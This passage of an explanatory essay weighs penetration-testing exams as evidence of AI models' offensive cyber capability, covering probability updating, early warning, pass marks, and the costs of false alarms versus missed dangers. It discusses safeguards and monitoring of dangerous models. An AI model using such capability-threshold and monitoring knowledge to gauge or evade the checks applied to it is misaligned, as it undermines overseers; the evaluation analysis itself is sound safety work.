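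Adding more exams helps less when they test many of the same skills. If two hard exams were independent, passing both would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 69%. But a model that passes the OSCP+ is more likely to pass the CPTS whether or not it is dangerous, because many of the same skills help with both. The probability after passing both would be somewhere between 43%, the figure for one pass, and 69%, and perhaps close to 43%.

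An assessor can learn more from a single exam by reading the full log as well as the verdict. Kaur points out that relabelling a result can't add information to it. But reducing the log to "pass" discards how long the model took, which routes it tried and whether it found flaws the examiners hadn't planted.

### Early warning, public yardstick or distraction

One reason to use exams is that they are easy to run and can give early warning. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its core tests "early-warning evaluations" and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI has responded similarly to a simple test. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of CTFs in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February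 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

That episode supports using cheap tests, but it also shows a weakness of pass marks. With a pass mark of 70%, the result would have gone from a clear fail to a pass in three months. Points or completed stages give earlier warning than a pass or fail result. A penetration-testing exam can no longer give early warning about the leading models, since OpenAI has already rated one Critical. Exams could still help with smaller models and those that anyone can download, which are some months behind and whose developers may not be able to afford a range like Zero Energy.

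If an outside examiner gave every model the same exam, the public could also compare developers without relying on their own accounts. Developers redact parts of their safety reports, and Anthropic concedes that one organisation's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. But people may read more into an exam result than it supports. "Passed the penetration testers' exam" sounds like a statement about danger, and it would be equally true of Sol and Astra. The results work best for stating the minimum a model can do, such as "this model can take over an unpatched server without help".

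Those who prefer threat-based tests can reply that exams take time away from more useful testing, and that a developer could use a fail to claim that a model was safe. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the bottlenecks that hold attackers back, such as discovering unknown flaws, writing complex malware and attacking hardened targets. The objection is strong for the most capable models, whose exam results are almost certain in advance. It is weaker for less capable models, because an exam takes a few hours and could show whether the more expensive threat-based tests are worth running.

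### What each mistake costs

A risk assessor can make two mistakes: raising a false alarm about a harmless model, or missing a dangerous one. Let $C$ be the cost of needless precautions and $M$ the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the precautions would prevent the harm, they are worth taking when the probability of danger $p$ satisfies

$$pM > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

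OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose, again for illustration, that releasing a dangerous model without precautions has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. Then $M$ is $2 billion. If extra safeguards cost $100 million, they are worth adding whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5%.

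If the starting probability is 20%, the developer should add the safeguards before the model takes any exam. Neither result on the hard exam would change that decision, because the probability stays above 5% either way. A fail on the easy exam could change it by lowering the probability to 3%, but only if the elicitation was good. With the bad scaffold, a fail lowers the probability only to 13%, so the developer should keep the safeguards.

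A more drastic response needs stronger evidence. If halting development would cost $1 billion, a halt is justified only when the risk estimate is above about 33%. Of the two exams, only the hard one would push the estimate that high if the model passed. Even so, a developer with a 43% estimate should usually run a deep dive first, because it costs far less than a halt and could raise or lower the estimate substantially.

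False alarms can affect users and staff as well as the developer's budget. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. Staff may also start to ignore alarms if exams set off many false ones.

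Missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm, especially when the developer can't correct the mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards after release or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do neither. Downloadable models therefore warrant precautions at a lower probability of danger, and a model's failure on an exam is a particularly weak reason to release it for download.
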